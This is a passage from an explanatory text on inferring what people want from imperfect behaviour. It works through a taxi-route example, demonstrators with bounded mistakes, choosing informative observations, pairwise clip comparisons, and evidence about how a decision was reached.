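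This reasoning works on the taxi grid. Suppose the observer knows that one driver loses at most 2 points per trip compared with the best route. This driver's detour past work is then compatible with both the true reward, which has no penalty-free cells, and the false reward that makes three cells in the right-hand column free. A second driver, known to lose at most half a point, takes the direct route. The direct route is one point worse than the detour under the false reward, so the observer can reject that reward without knowing either driver's routines.

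Kim and colleagues proved that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of remaining rewards, and gave conditions under which the set shrinks to rewards that make the truly optimal behaviour optimal. This can happen even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as under every wrong reward at least one demonstrator would exceed their limit. They also constructed cases in which two standard methods, one based on a Boltzmann-like model and the other on ranking demonstrators, keep a fixed error while Kim and colleagues' guarantee becomes arbitrarily tight.

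However, the limits must be correct, and all the demonstrators must share the same true reward. Two drivers with different favourite streets would violate the second condition. The set of remaining rewards always includes one that is equal everywhere, under which nobody makes mistakes. The demonstrations alone cannot exclude such a reward, so Kim and colleagues add further criteria to avoid choosing it.

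Mistakes can reveal preferences that perfect behaviour would hide. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, so an observer learns nothing about which reward the person prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, but the observer has to know about the optimism to draw the right conclusion.

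### Choosing more informative observations

An observer who can influence the situation may learn more from one well-chosen trip than from months of watching. After the five taxi rides, the observer could mention the bicycle. If the passenger still takes a taxi, the odds in favour of "taxi-lover" rise to 20 to 1, from 1.32 to 1. If the passenger cycles, the odds become 2.7 to 1 in favour of "neutral".

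Removing an alternative instead tests whether the agent considers another one. Neutral people and taxi-lovers both strongly prefer cycling to walking, so during a taxi strike they would cycle 99.9% of the time if they considered it. A passenger who walks almost certainly either has not thought of cycling or detests it. A passenger who cycles may have known about the bicycle all along, but the strike may also have prompted them to look for alternatives, in which case the ride is weak evidence about whether they considered cycling in the first five days.

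Tasks with an obvious goal can reveal options too. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers assumed that professional tennis players want to win, and then inferred the players' beliefs about the effects of different serves. Cundy and Filan similarly used known targets in Wikispeedia to estimate how many pages players could navigate to expertly. An observer could learn a taxi driver's routines from paid trips with known destinations, and then use them to interpret what the driver does in their free time. This works only if the driver uses the same routines in both settings.

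Direct questions can remove habit from the decision. The observer could show the driver two clips that start two cells north of B and end at B, one direct and one past the workplace, and ask which is better. In Marklund and Van Roy's model, such judgements also depend on the person's beliefs about what will follow, but those beliefs cancel here because both clips end in the same place. With $\beta = 1$, a driver who only has a habit would prefer the direct route 88% of the time, while one for whom the three cells carry no penalty would prefer it 27% of the time. Five independent answers favouring the direct route would give odds of about 377 to 1 for habit.

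Marklund and Van Roy also proved that, under two assumptions, any reward that explains all of a person's comparisons in this way correctly represents what the person wants, even if the person is wrong about the environment. The first is that some reward can represent the person's preferences about the long-run future. The second is that the person judges each clip by how they imagine events would continue, and expects its effects to fade eventually. Expecting effects to fade is reasonable for a taxi detour but less so for a decision with permanent consequences. People may also judge a route differently on a screen than in traffic.

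When someone's actions don't reveal what they want, evidence about how they reach a decision can help. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by losing. If she wants the money, she calls because her cards suggest that she will win. If she wants to flatter him, she calls because his confident manner suggests that she will lose. An observer could distinguish these motives by looking at which information her decision depends on, but would still have to know what the quantities in her head represent. The pauses of the London taxi drivers are a modest example of such evidence.
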